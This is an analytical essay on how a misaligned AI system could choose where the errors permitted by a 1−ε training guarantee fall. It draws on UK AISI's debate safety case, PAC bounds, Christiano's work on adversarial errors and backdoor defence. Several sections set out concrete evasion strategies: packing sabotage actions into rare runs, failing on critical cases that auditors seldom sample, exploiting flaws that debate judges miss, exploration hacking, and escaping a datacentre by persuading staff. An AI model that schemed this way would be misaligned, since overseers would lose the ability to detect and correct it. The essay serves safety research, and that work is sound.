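# When an AI system can choose where its remaining errors fall

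## What a 1−ε guarantee promises and what it leaves open

Mathematical guarantees about trained AI systems usually limit how often a system goes wrong. They guarantee that the system is right in at least a fraction 1−ε of cases, where ε (epsilon), the error tolerance, is a small number such as 0.001 and each case is weighted by how often it occurs. Such a guarantee doesn't specify which cases make up the remaining ε. For most uses of machine learning, that hardly matters. A spam filter that misfiles one message in a thousand is a good one, and nobody thinks it chooses which message to misfile. But the choice of cases could matter a great deal with a misaligned system, meaning one that has aims its developers did not intend, if it can tell which of its answers are important.

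The Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute raised this problem in its May 2025 research agenda. The team wrote that guarantees based on learning theory will usually give a success rate of 1−ε. Standard theory treats the failures as "randomly distributed according to the underlying data distribution", but the worst case for safety is an advanced model that could "strategically control the failures". The agenda covers this point in two sentences, without numbers. In the discussion below the agenda, Geoffrey Irving, then at the institute, added that learning theory might offer some insight into this residual error, meaning the failures that remain after training has succeeded by its own standard.

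### Why the team settles for 1−ε

The agenda's central tool is what the team calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process with enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity) yields a system that meets a stated specification. The team wants such proofs because tests on today's models may be too weak as evidence about much more capable ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the team's plans, Pfau explained that test sets cover some of the behaviour that matters, but nobody can list all the cases in advance. The ideal would be a proof that a model writes only safe code, free of backdoors, on any input, but that seems out of reach. So the team hopes to prove that a training game has only safe outcomes once training has converged, and then to gather evidence that it did converge. Gathering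 that evidence is itself an open problem, since a model might avoid certain high-reward behaviour in training to keep it from being reinforced (exploration hacking).

"Asymptotic" means that the errors vanish only in the limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard decomposition to explain why a real system always falls short of its training objective. A finite network cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, a finite sample misrepresents the world a little, and an optimiser with finite computing time stops before reaching the best available setting. Each shortfall is zero or positive, so they cannot cancel. One can accept this without accepting the paper's larger conclusion that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

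The team starts with honesty as its specification, and its main candidate for a training method is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a person can judge the debate even when the question is too hard for them to answer directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes a single step, and the disagreement eventually narrows to which version of a library the production environment runs, which a human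 can check without reading the rest of the code.

UK AISI's 1−ε guarantee depends on solving the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in December 2020. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is flawed, although neither can find the flaw. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that a huge number has no factors, and split the claim into one subclaim for each range of possible factors. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but the honest debater can't say which subclaim is false without finding the factor, and nobody knows how to do that in reasonable time for large enough numbers.

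Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their version of debate, a "prover" breaks its answer into subclaims and an "estimator" only assigns them probabilities. The prover gains by showing that a probability is too high or too low, so it no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed. In the July 2026 revision, they claim to mitigate the problem of arguments with hidden flaws under certain assumptions. The guarantee has the form the agenda anticipated. At every approximate equilibrium of the game (roughly, when neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, with the prover committing first), the prover's answer is correct with probability above 1−5ε over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl,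 Pfau and colleagues (2025) base a structured argument for safety on a premise of the same form.

The theorem requires that the prover be able to answer every subquestion and that its argument be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is and d is the number of levels of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put ρ at 4 for a claim about what the majority of studies of a drug show, when two thirds of the studies agree. With five levels and ε = 0.001, each condition could fail on no more than about one question in four million. (This figure and the other worked numbers below are this report's own calculations.) Even when these requirements are met, the guarantee concerns only what share of questions the prover gets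 right.

### What the theorem bounds

The simplest guarantee of this type comes from probably-approximately-correct (PAC) learning, a model of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced. *Lecture 24* (2025), a set of university lecture notes, gives the standard version. Examples x come from a distribution D, and a true rule c* labels each of them yes or no. A learner sees some labelled examples and picks a rule h from a class H. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with the truth on a fresh example:

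err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c*(x)], with x drawn from D.

"Approximately correct" means that this error is at most ε. "Probably" means that the learner achieves this except with some small probability δ, which covers the bad luck of an unrepresentative sample. If H is finite and the learner sees

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

independent examples, then with probability at least 1−δ every rule in H that fits all of them has error at most ε.

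To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1−ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m right is below |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

For a class of 2^20 rules (about a million, or as many as 20 bits can specify), with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. Multiplying their sum by 1/ε, or 1,000, gives about 18,500 examples. Nobody trains a large language model by choosing among a million rules, so this number only illustrates how the guarantee works. If no rule in the class is perfect, a second theorem in the notes applies, with 1/(2ε²) in place of 1/ε and ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). It also controls only total error,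 ensuring that the error measured on the sample lies within ε of the true error, and for the same class it needs about 9.6 million examples.

The agenda's wording needs a correction because the theorem assumes that examples arrive at random, not that failures are random. After training, a rule fails on a fixed set of inputs, and the theorem bounds the total probability of that set under D. The proof does not depend on which inputs are in the set. A rule that fails on the most trivial 0.05% of questions has the same error as one that fails on the most consequential 0.05%.

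The bound covers every rule that fits the examples, even one chosen maliciously, so it still holds under strategic placement, where the system positions its failures to serve an aim of its own. As long as deployment presents the same distribution of cases as training, choosing where to fail does not let a system fail more often than ε allows. But a reader who takes a low error rate to mean a low rate of harm assumes that errors fall randomly with respect to how important each case is, and the theorem gives no reason to think they do.

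The inference can fail even if the system isn't scheming. Suppose one case in 10,000 is critical. A sample of 18,500 examples will contain about two critical cases on average, and with probability around 16% it will contain none. A rule that is wrong on every critical case and right on all others would then fit the sample perfectly, so a learner could arrive at it by accident.

### How large the gap is

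Let S be some subset of cases that matters especially, and let p be its probability under D. The failures inside S cannot weigh more than ε in total, and they cannot weigh more than S itself. The failure rate within S is therefore at most

min(1, ε/p).

With ε = 0.001, the failure rate on a subset S that makes up a tenth of all cases is at most 1%. If S makes up a hundredth, the limit is 10%. If its share p is ε or less, the system could fail on every case in S without violating the guarantee.

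Imagine a million equally likely tasks, of which 100 are critical. The error tolerance is 0.001, so the system may fail on 1,000 tasks. If those failures are spread at random, the expected number of critical failures is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the chance of even one is a little under 10%. If the system chooses where to fail, it can fail on all 100 critical tasks and do everything else correctly. Its overall error rate is then 0.0001, a tenth of what the guarantee allows.

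The second system is better by the usual measure. An auditor who checks 1,000 tasks at random will find one failure on average in the first system, but about nine times in ten will find none in the second.

Harm can be put into the same terms. Let the harm of a case be the damage done if the system fails on it, and suppose that the system uses its whole allowance of errors. Then the expected harm per case is

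- ε × (average harm over all cases), if the failures fall at random;
- ε × (average harm over the most harmful ε fraction of cases), if they fall in the worst places.

Suppose a failure on an ordinary task causes 1 unit of harm and a failure on a critical task causes 10,000. For three error tolerances, the table gives the total harm over the million tasks and the number of examples the PAC bound requires for the class of 2^20 rules.

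| Error tolerance ε | Examples needed | Failures allowed | Expected harm, random placement | Harm, worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,900 |
| 0.0001 | 185,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1.85 million | 10 | 20 | 100,000 |

Each tenfold cut in ε reduces harm tenfold if the errors are placed at random. Under the worst placement, the first such cut requires ten times as many examples but barely reduces harm, because the system eliminates 900 harmless failures and keeps the 100 critical ones. Harm falls in proportion to ε only once ε is below the share of tasks that are critical.

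Even the worst placement of errors cannot do more harm than failing on every task would, so the ratio between the two kinds of harm never exceeds 1/ε. The ratio is 1 when every failure does the same amount of harm. Between these limits, it depends on how concentrated the harm is. In the first row, the ratio is about 500 out of a possible 1,000 because 100 tasks account for half of the total possible harm.

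Developers could sample critical tasks separately and apply the theorem to them alone. With 18,500 critical examples, the same class of rules would carry a 99.9% guarantee on critical tasks. But if critical tasks turn up once in 10,000, developers would have to go through about 185 million tasks drawn from ordinary use to collect that many, which is as many examples as the overall bound would need to force the critical failure rate down to 0.1%. Separate sampling therefore saves a great deal of labelling, but it doesn't shorten the wait for critical tasks to appear unless developers can create realistic ones. Developers would also have to recognise critical tasks, including those a misaligned system would be most likely to fail deliberately.

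## Assuming the worst placement and limiting the harm

Developers who cannot control where a system's errors fall may still limit the damage from a few errors. They can assume that the remaining failures will land on the worst possible cases, and design the deployment to survive them. Paul Christiano argued for this approach in *Handling adversarial errors*, nine years before the UK AISI agenda. The essay, from his blog on AI control, was last updated on 11 February 2016.

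Christiano observed that no training set contains every feature of the world a system will meet, so a learner will keep making mistakes in use, and it is hard to say much about when. He saw three possible responses. Researchers could abandon supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), but it is extremely effective in practice. They could try to understand it well enough to control which errors a learner makes, but nobody was close to that, and he wasn't sure the statements one would want to prove are even true. Or they could make systems robust to a small number of adversarial failures, which he thought was by far the least demanding option.

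This kind of robustness requires very little knowledge of the system. A design that survives any ten errors will survive them whether they are accidents, sabotage or something nobody foresaw, so developers don't have to settle whether the system has aims of its own. Christiano also used robustness as a diagnostic, because he thought that if a scheme collapses under adversarial errors, its training data may be missing something important, even if there is no adversary.

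His example was a scheme he had recently proposed. An AI system says whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To grade the answer, an overseer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the system if the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one of the halves, grades that answer in the same way, and continues down to a claim about a single number, which a person can check by hand. A system that makes no errors at any step must get the original question right.

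Suppose the system wrongly believes that 1 is prime. Its answer is wrong for every range that includes 1, but these answers agree with each other, so it loses reward only if the overseer's path ends at the number 1, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts. This counts as one error by the learner's standard, but the system will give the wrong final answer thousands of times before anyone corrects it.

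### Capping the number of mistakes

Christiano had in mind guarantees that, unlike the PAC bound, don't assume random examples. A mistake bound caps the total number of errors a learner makes on any sequence of cases, even one an adversary has chosen. The simplest learner with such a bound is the halving algorithm. It starts with a finite class H of rules, one of which is true. It answers each case by majority vote among the rules that have been right on every case so far, then sees the correct answer. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules but never the true one, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For a class of 2^20 rules, that means at most 20 mistakes over any number of cases in any order.

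The bound does not limit when those mistakes happen. A learner that made five mistakes over a million training cases may have 15 left, and all 15 could fall on critical cases in its first week of use. Longer training won't necessarily use them up, because the learner discards a false rule only when it meets a case that the rule gets wrong. The bound also holds only if the learner keeps receiving corrections. Christiano noted that if developers train a system for a month and then release a frozen copy, the copy may repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

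Corrections cost money, so an overseer might check only 1% of decisions, chosen at random. Christiano calculated that each mistake counted in the bound would then represent about 100 bad decisions, 99 that go unnoticed and one that is corrected. A bound of ten mistakes would allow about 1,000 bad decisions, and the halving algorithm's bound of 20 would allow about 2,000. If 100 tasks in a million were critical and the system failed on all of them, there would be a 37% chance that none of those failures was checked.

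Christiano concluded that an overseer needs a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising. His sequel, *Handling errors with arguments*, proposes using competition between AI systems to do this, and argues that this produces good behaviour if the systems satisfy a suitable online guarantee (one that holds while learning continues).

### When a few errors are affordable

A cap on errors protects people only if each error does limited damage. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. A situation is not low-stakes if, for instance, the system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

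The formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions. The latency k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of what the system has just done. And ρ is the largest difference in expected utility that any single decision can make, assuming aligned behaviour afterwards. (It is unrelated to the ρ in the prover-estimator theorem.) The goal is a total utility within

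O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned system would achieve, where O hides a constant factor. The setting counts as low-stakes when ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as deployment goes on.

Christiano's argument for the bound assigns to each decision the loss it would cause if all later decisions were aligned. These losses add up to the system's total shortfall, and continued training reduces them. For gradient descent, the standard training method, the √T bound is a theorem only if the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false bottoms, and the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano still expected a similar bound to hold for them, on heuristic grounds. He also warned that a low-stakes situation is not necessarily safe, since it could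 deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues built their safety case of May 2025 on this definition. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, in an offline datacentre with no external connection. Developers send in a question, the agent works for about 12 hours (replacing one to two weeks of human labour) and returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system, which cannot run code, advises the researchers and needs a separate safety argument. For the agent, a developer would have to defend four key claims:

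1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, online training keeps the error rate from drifting past ε, which is slightly larger than ε′.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes given an error rate of ε.

The authors do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this form. The first claim, in particular, needs evidence that the system isn't exploration hacking, and nobody knows how to get that evidence.

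Online training supports the third claim. Each answer or action goes to debate, and every k steps the developers retrain the system on the results, with the same reward as before. If the questions change, or the system starts behaving differently in deployment, its error rate may rise for a while, but retraining should bring it back down.

But retraining does not remove the residual error. With a perfect training objective, the shortfall would be O(ρk√T). For an imperfect one, Buhl and colleagues give a bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T) in a footnote, where every residual error causes the full loss ρ. If k is 1 and ε′ is 0.001, and we ignore the hidden constants, the two terms are equal at a million decisions. After that, the second term is larger, and the average loss per decision levels off near ρε′ instead of shrinking towards zero.

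The authors address error placement in the fourth claim. They worry that a scheming system could produce harmful outputs exactly where the human judges fail to catch them, and that these errors could form a coordinated plan. Since they cannot tell where the judges fail or what would follow, they assume that each error has the worst possible outcome. The version that UK AISI posted online describes this as treating the system as "a maximally competent schemer". They could have argued instead that training catches the most severe errors, but they didn't base the case on that.

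Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that would produce an unacceptable outcome. The paper names false research papers, malicious code in the exported files, and the agent's escape from the datacentre as three routes to such an outcome, but works through only the first. For that route, threat modelling would have to show that effective research sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, such as faking data or planting a bug, and a calculation would have to show that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

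### Counting bad actions in a run

Suppose a run has 200 actions, the error rate is 0.001 and sabotage takes three bad actions. The expected number of errors per run is 0.2. If errors are independent, three or more occur in about 0.11% of runs.

But a bound on the average error rate does not make errors independent. A system could behave perfectly in 14 runs out of 15 and take exactly three bad actions in the fifteenth. It would still average 0.2 errors per run, but it would reach Z in 6.7% of runs, nearly sixty times as often as if its errors were independent. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative count reaches Z is at most its average divided by Z, so no system with this average could reach Z more often. At two runs a day, concentrating the errors would raise the number of sabotaged runs from less than one a year to about 49.

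The table shows how the two figures respond when developers improve the error rate or make sabotage harder.

| Error rate ε | Bad actions needed, Z | Runs reaching Z, independent errors | Runs reaching Z, worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | 10 | about 2 in 100 trillion | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 0.00013% | 0.67% |

If one bad action is enough to cause the harm, the risk is unacceptable and hardly depends on how the errors are arranged. Requiring more bad actions greatly reduces the risk when errors are independent. But under the worst arrangement, raising the number required, Z, from three to ten reduces the risk only from 6.7% to 2%.

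Buhl and colleagues call this step straightforward. As evidence, they propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate, the number of actions and Z (item E4.5 in their diagram). An expected number alone supports only the Markov figure. They do address independence between runs, saying the argument works only if each run is isolated, because otherwise errors could accumulate from one run to the next. They list two ways isolation might fail (D4.4). The system might interfere with the reset, or copies of it might coordinate without communicating, because they run on the same underlying model.

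They state no such condition for errors within a run, and resetting the datacentre would not supply one. The system needs no memory of other runs to concentrate its errors, because it could follow a fixed rule, such as making three bad actions whenever the question concerns a topic that comes up once in 15 runs. Online training would correct this behaviour if debate caught it, but by assumption the remaining errors are the ones that debate misses. The 0.11% figure would hold if each action had at most a 0.001 chance of being bad, regardless of the question and of what had happened earlier in the run. That is a much stronger guarantee than one about the average over questions.

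The result also depends on what counts as one action, which the authors leave as an open problem. If developers divided the same run into 2,000 smaller actions with the same error rate per action, the expected number of errors per run would rise from 0.2 to two.

Marie Buhl herself has called the fourth claim "the weakest part" of the sketch. In the comments on the online version, a reader predicted that the AI systems would subvert the whole set-up, for instance by persuading a human to let them out. Replying as Marie_DB, she agreed that the paper gives too little emphasis to the possibility that the set-up "just won't be upheld", whether because the agent persuades someone or because it tampers with its online training. She described this part as a stop-gap and said the team had spent less time on it because they ultimately want to cover high-stakes settings. She was still more optimistic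 than the commenter that developers could contain these problems by other means for some period, with debate catching the subtler sabotage.

### Checking the same answer several times

The paper also describes a safeguard for the agent's final output, in which a "checker" version of the model debates the finished research paper several times. The developers use the output only if it passes every time. Suppose each check wrongly passes a false paper with probability 0.01. If the checks fail independently, a false paper passes all five with probability 0.01^5, or 10^-10. If the same false papers fool the checker every time, the last four checks add nothing and the probability is still 0.01.

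Even a small overlap in what the checks miss undoes most of the gain from combining them. If one false paper in 1,000 contains a flaw that no check can detect, the failure rate cannot drop below 0.001, however many checks the developers run. A flaw that a capable system has chosen because debate misses it is likely to escape the other checks too.

Three of the safety case's four authors have since written about this difficulty. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI research agents could produce misleading safety assessments even without scheming. They explain that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. According to the accompanying post, debate may not work for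 research tasks that are hard to supervise, because it has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

### Extending the approach to high stakes

Where one bad action can be catastrophic, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining comes after the damage. Buhl and colleagues propose making the correction before any action takes effect. The system would generate many candidate actions, and a process like online training would hold the error rate among them at ε. Choosing among many candidates might then cut the loss further. They think this might repair the third claim but not the fourth. Like repeated checks, it works only if the candidates for a given question do not all share the same flaw.

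The UK AISI agenda suggests averaging over a large number of outputs, so that no single response takes effect alone. This would help against a system that fails occasionally on any question, but would do little against one that fails every time on a few chosen questions, because averaging identical wrong answers doesn't correct them.

*Unexploitable search*, a further proposal from the team, tries to break up the coordination itself. Many tasks have a large number of acceptable answers, and a misaligned system could choose among them to serve a hidden aim. Asked which experiments to prioritise, for example, it might give advice that is sound on each occasion while never mentioning what the researchers have overlooked. The proposed remedy is a game between two players:

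1. Bob chooses a test for "evil" outputs and hides it from Alice.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the output passes Bob's test, Alice wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an output of similar quality that passes.

Since Alice cannot know which test Bob chose, her best strategy is to vary her outputs. With unlimited computing power, she ends up choosing uniformly at random among all high-quality outputs. If every bad output has a good one of similar quality near it, at least half of her outputs will be good.

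A system that gives a bad output half the time would be useless in a high-stakes setting, and one commenter saw no way to get from a half to nearly zero. A defender of the proposal conceded that high-stakes safety would need a very strong assumption, which probably doesn't hold for backdoors in code. The proposal's more modest aim is to stop outputs from working together over time toward a hidden goal. If a plan needs ten particular outputs to serve that goal, and each independently does so half the time, the plan succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. It is an open question whether the game still works for players with limited computing power.

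Some guarantees are possible even when some mistakes are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm for an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. Both the agent's total shortfall and the number of times it asks grow more slowly than the number of decisions. But the result assumes that the agent follows the algorithm and asks when it should, and a system that wanted to fail at a critical moment would have no reason to ask.

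### When the human judges are wrong

Errors can also come from the human judges that debate relies on. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in the oversight of more capable models. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) gives mathematical results on a related danger, that a learned reward function can look accurate on its training examples and still lead to poor decisions because the system exploits the places where the function is wrong.

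The team responds by assuming the worst placement for human errors as well. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. In the discussion under the UK AISI agenda, Irving proposed changing the debate protocol to report uncertainty whenever some placement of those errors could flip the answer.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sketches how this might work. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may rewrite the human answers however he likes for any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every such rewriting. Listing all the questions Bob wants to reject would be impractical, so the protocol asks a frozen copy of Bob about each question separately. The copy would need to have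 worked out a great deal in advance.

A harder problem is deciding which questions the fraction refers to. People may be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions within that 0.1%. The judges could then be wrong about everything the debaters ask them.

The rule may also be too strict to be useful. One commenter imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program halts. If the debate is about one program, Bob can rewrite every answer that bears on it, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Alice can then establish only what she could prove without the oracle.

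The same commenter asked how to verify ε for questions that have no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Another was to set ε by usefulness, raising it until the protocol stops making progress on the research and then lowering it slightly. This shows how much human error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but the judges' actual error rate could be higher.

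## Proving something about where the errors fall

Designing for the worst placement is demanding, and it fails where a single error can be catastrophic. The alternative is to understand trained systems well enough to show that the worst placement won't occur. Irving's comment about residual error, in the discussion under UK AISI's agenda, suggests this approach. He was writing about inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its developers intended. Work on the agenda had made him think that exploration hacking might be a larger part of that problem than he had supposed, which encouraged him because exploration hacking might be tractable. He also thought learning theory might contribute, but he proposed no theorem.

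Christiano's more serious doubt about this approach was whether the statements one would want to prove are true at all. So it matters which statements about where the errors fall are plausible.

### Reasons to expect mild errors

Buhl and colleagues assume worst-case errors in their safety case, but they don't think the worst case is likely. They write that, given a theorem that holds the error rate to ε, we should in practice put significant weight on "something like full intent alignment", meaning that the system is trying to do what people want, or at least on it not being egregiously misaligned. One reason they give is that people may be less likely to misjudge severe errors than trivial ones, in which case the remaining errors would be inconsequential. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident.

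The step from a low error rate to good intentions works by elimination. Suppose developers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that training will produce an honest system, a 40% chance of one that is dishonest often enough to exceed ε, and a 10% chance of one that is dishonest only in a few chosen cases. The theorem rules out the frequently dishonest system. The chance of honesty rises from 50% to 83%, so the theorem does support more confidence in alignment. But the chance of selective dishonesty also rises, from 10% to 17%. Honesty is still five times as likely as selective dishonesty, because that ratio comes entirely from the developers' starting estimates.

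To prove more than this, one would have to show that training rarely produces selective dishonesty. One argument for this is that a selectively dishonest system needs all the abilities of an honest one, plus the ability to recognise when to fail, and this extra ability earns no reward on cases that the judges assess correctly. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the inductive bias of training, meaning which of the many solutions that fit the data training tends to find.

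Irving is wary of trusting how models generalise. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he recalled Sparrow, a chatbot his team at DeepMind trained around 2022. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after the team trained it on some poetry, it would write extremely racist poems. Its failures clustered in a domain that its safety training had missed, though nobody suspects it of scheming. This is one anecdote about an old model, and Irving allowed that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much.

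Suppose judges catch severe errors more reliably than trivial ones, missing 0.1% of the severe errors and 10% of the trivial ones. If a system makes both kinds equally often by accident, about 99% of the errors that get past the judges will be trivial. But a miss rate of 0.1% could mean that every severe error has one chance in 1,000 of passing, or that one severe error in 1,000 passes every time. In the second case, a system that can identify the errors that always pass will make only those, and the judges will miss all of them.

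A proof would therefore need a minimum detection rate for every severe error, including those a capable system has searched for. An average over a sample of errors does not establish that minimum. Even without a proof, it would be useful to know whether the correlation exists. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human judgements with the truth. Researchers could also use these trials to record how severe each missed error was. Buhl and colleagues warn that results from these fields may not apply to questions without checkable answers.

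In some areas the correlation may even be reversed. Irving notes that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge) for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Approving a flawed safety scheme is about as severe an error as a judge could make, and judges would be inclined to make it. Severity may also be hard to see in any single error. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their checks might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

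The UK AISI agenda contains a related intuition that accidental mistakes are less bad than intentional ones. Most debates have at least one fragile step. For example, a debater may restate the problem before presenting several pieces of evidence, and an error in the restatement invalidates everything after it. An accidental mistake could fall on any step, while an intentional one would fall on the fragile step. The team asks for a proof that avoiding only intentional mistakes requires weaker stability conditions than avoiding all mistakes. If someone could also show that training removes intentional mistakes, the remaining ones might behave like random failures. Both results would first require a mathematical definition of an intentional mistake.

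### Bounding the error on many groups at once

Some existing theorems restrict where errors can fall. The most direct approach is to require a low error rate on many subsets of cases as well as overall. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, study how to learn a single predictor that does well on every group in a collection fixed in advance. The groups may overlap. On each group, the predictor's error must be within ε of the lowest error that any rule in a comparison class achieves on that group.

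If some rule in the class is perfect, the ordinary PAC argument shows why this is possible. We apply it inside each group separately. With probability at least 1−δ, every rule that fits the data has error at most ε on every group, provided that each group contributes at least

(1/ε)(ln|H| + ln|G| + ln(1/δ))

examples, where |G| is the number of groups. The extra term ln|G| is the price of having all the bounds hold at once, and it is small. In the earlier example of 2^20 rules, a million groups raise the requirement from 18,500 examples to about 32,300 for each group, and one example can count towards many groups.

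Rare groups still require many ordinary cases, for the same reason that critical tasks do. A group that makes up one case in 10,000 would require about 323 million.

A guarantee of this kind would block some of the strategies described earlier. A system that takes three bad actions out of 200 on a certain topic has an error rate of 1.5% there, so a limit of 0.1% per group rules this out if the topic is on the list. But the system could still spread its failures thinly over every topic, user and date, and choose them by a feature the developers never listed, such as whether a correct answer would help them notice a problem with the system.

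Developers also cannot list every possible subset and require a low error rate on each. The cases on which a system fails form a subset with an error rate of 100%, so this requirement would rule out all errors. No finite sample can guarantee zero errors for a rich class of rules.

### Declining to answer

Another approach lets the learner abstain. In the simplest version, the learner keeps every rule in its class that fits the training data and answers only when all of those rules agree. If the true rule is in the class, it is among those kept, so the learner never gives a wrong answer, even if an adversary picks the questions. But it may hardly ever answer. If, for each input, the class contains a rule that is wrong on that input alone, the learner will abstain on everything it hasn't already seen.

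In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) accept a few errors so that their learner can answer more often. Their algorithm takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which may come from anywhere. It picks a predictor, then searches for another rule that fits the training data but disagrees with the predictor on many test inputs. It abstains where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

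The theorem limits both the share of the test batch that the learner answers wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs on which it abstains. The true rule must belong to a class of finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The test inputs need not resemble the training inputs.

This improves on the PAC bound because the limit holds even for a batch made up entirely of critical cases. With 1,000 such cases and a limit of 1%, the learner could answer at most ten wrongly, though it might decline to answer the other 990. In a mixed batch, the learner could still get every critical case wrong, as under the PAC bound. If 100 tasks in a million are critical, a 1% limit allows 10,000 errors, which could include all 100.

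The theorem also assumes that the adversary controls only the inputs, while the developers' algorithm faithfully decides when to abstain. If a misaligned system makes that decision, it can answer when it should abstain. Developers could take the decision away from it by training several systems and abstaining whenever the systems disagree, but this fails if they all give the same wrong answer.

### Detecting a planted failure

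Eight years after his essay on adversarial errors, Christiano returned to a version of the problem with Hilton, Lecomte and Xu. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, while changing its behaviour on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender then receives a function and an input, and must judge whether the input is a trigger. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can succeed with high probability.

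Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. Whatever the trigger is, the attacker must find a function in the same class, H, that differs from the original on that input. A function that differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs works for at most that fraction of triggers, so all such functions in H together work for at most |H|ε. With 2^20 functions and an ε of one in a billion, the attacker has a suitable function for at most about 0.1% of possible triggers.

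At ε = 0.001 this argument gives no useful bound, because |H|ε is far above 1. Christiano and colleagues have a stronger defence, based on a vote among functions, that works roughly when ε is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension. A class of 2^20 functions has a VC dimension of at most 20, so their result still applies at this error rate.

That defence may need unlimited computing power. Under cryptographic assumptions, the paper proves that no defence that runs within realistic computing limits works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is roughly all programs of manageable size. Large neural networks are closer to that class than to a list of a million rules. The UK AISI agenda lists a follow-up problem as open, which is to separate efficient defendability from efficient PAC learnability.

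If the system picks the trigger, the counting argument fails, since one altered function with one convenient trigger is enough. How far the random-trigger assumption applies to a scheming system depends on where its opportunities come from. If they come from accidents in the outside world, the system has to be ready to fail in whatever situation comes up, which is somewhat like facing a random trigger. If it can wait for a type of case it already handles differently, the theorem offers no protection.

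### What training tends to find

None of these theorems addresses how likely training is to produce a system that places its errors strategically. UK AISI hopes that singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for learning systems that include neural networks, can help here. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to explain how training could favour a misaligned solution even when the data uniquely specify the aligned one.

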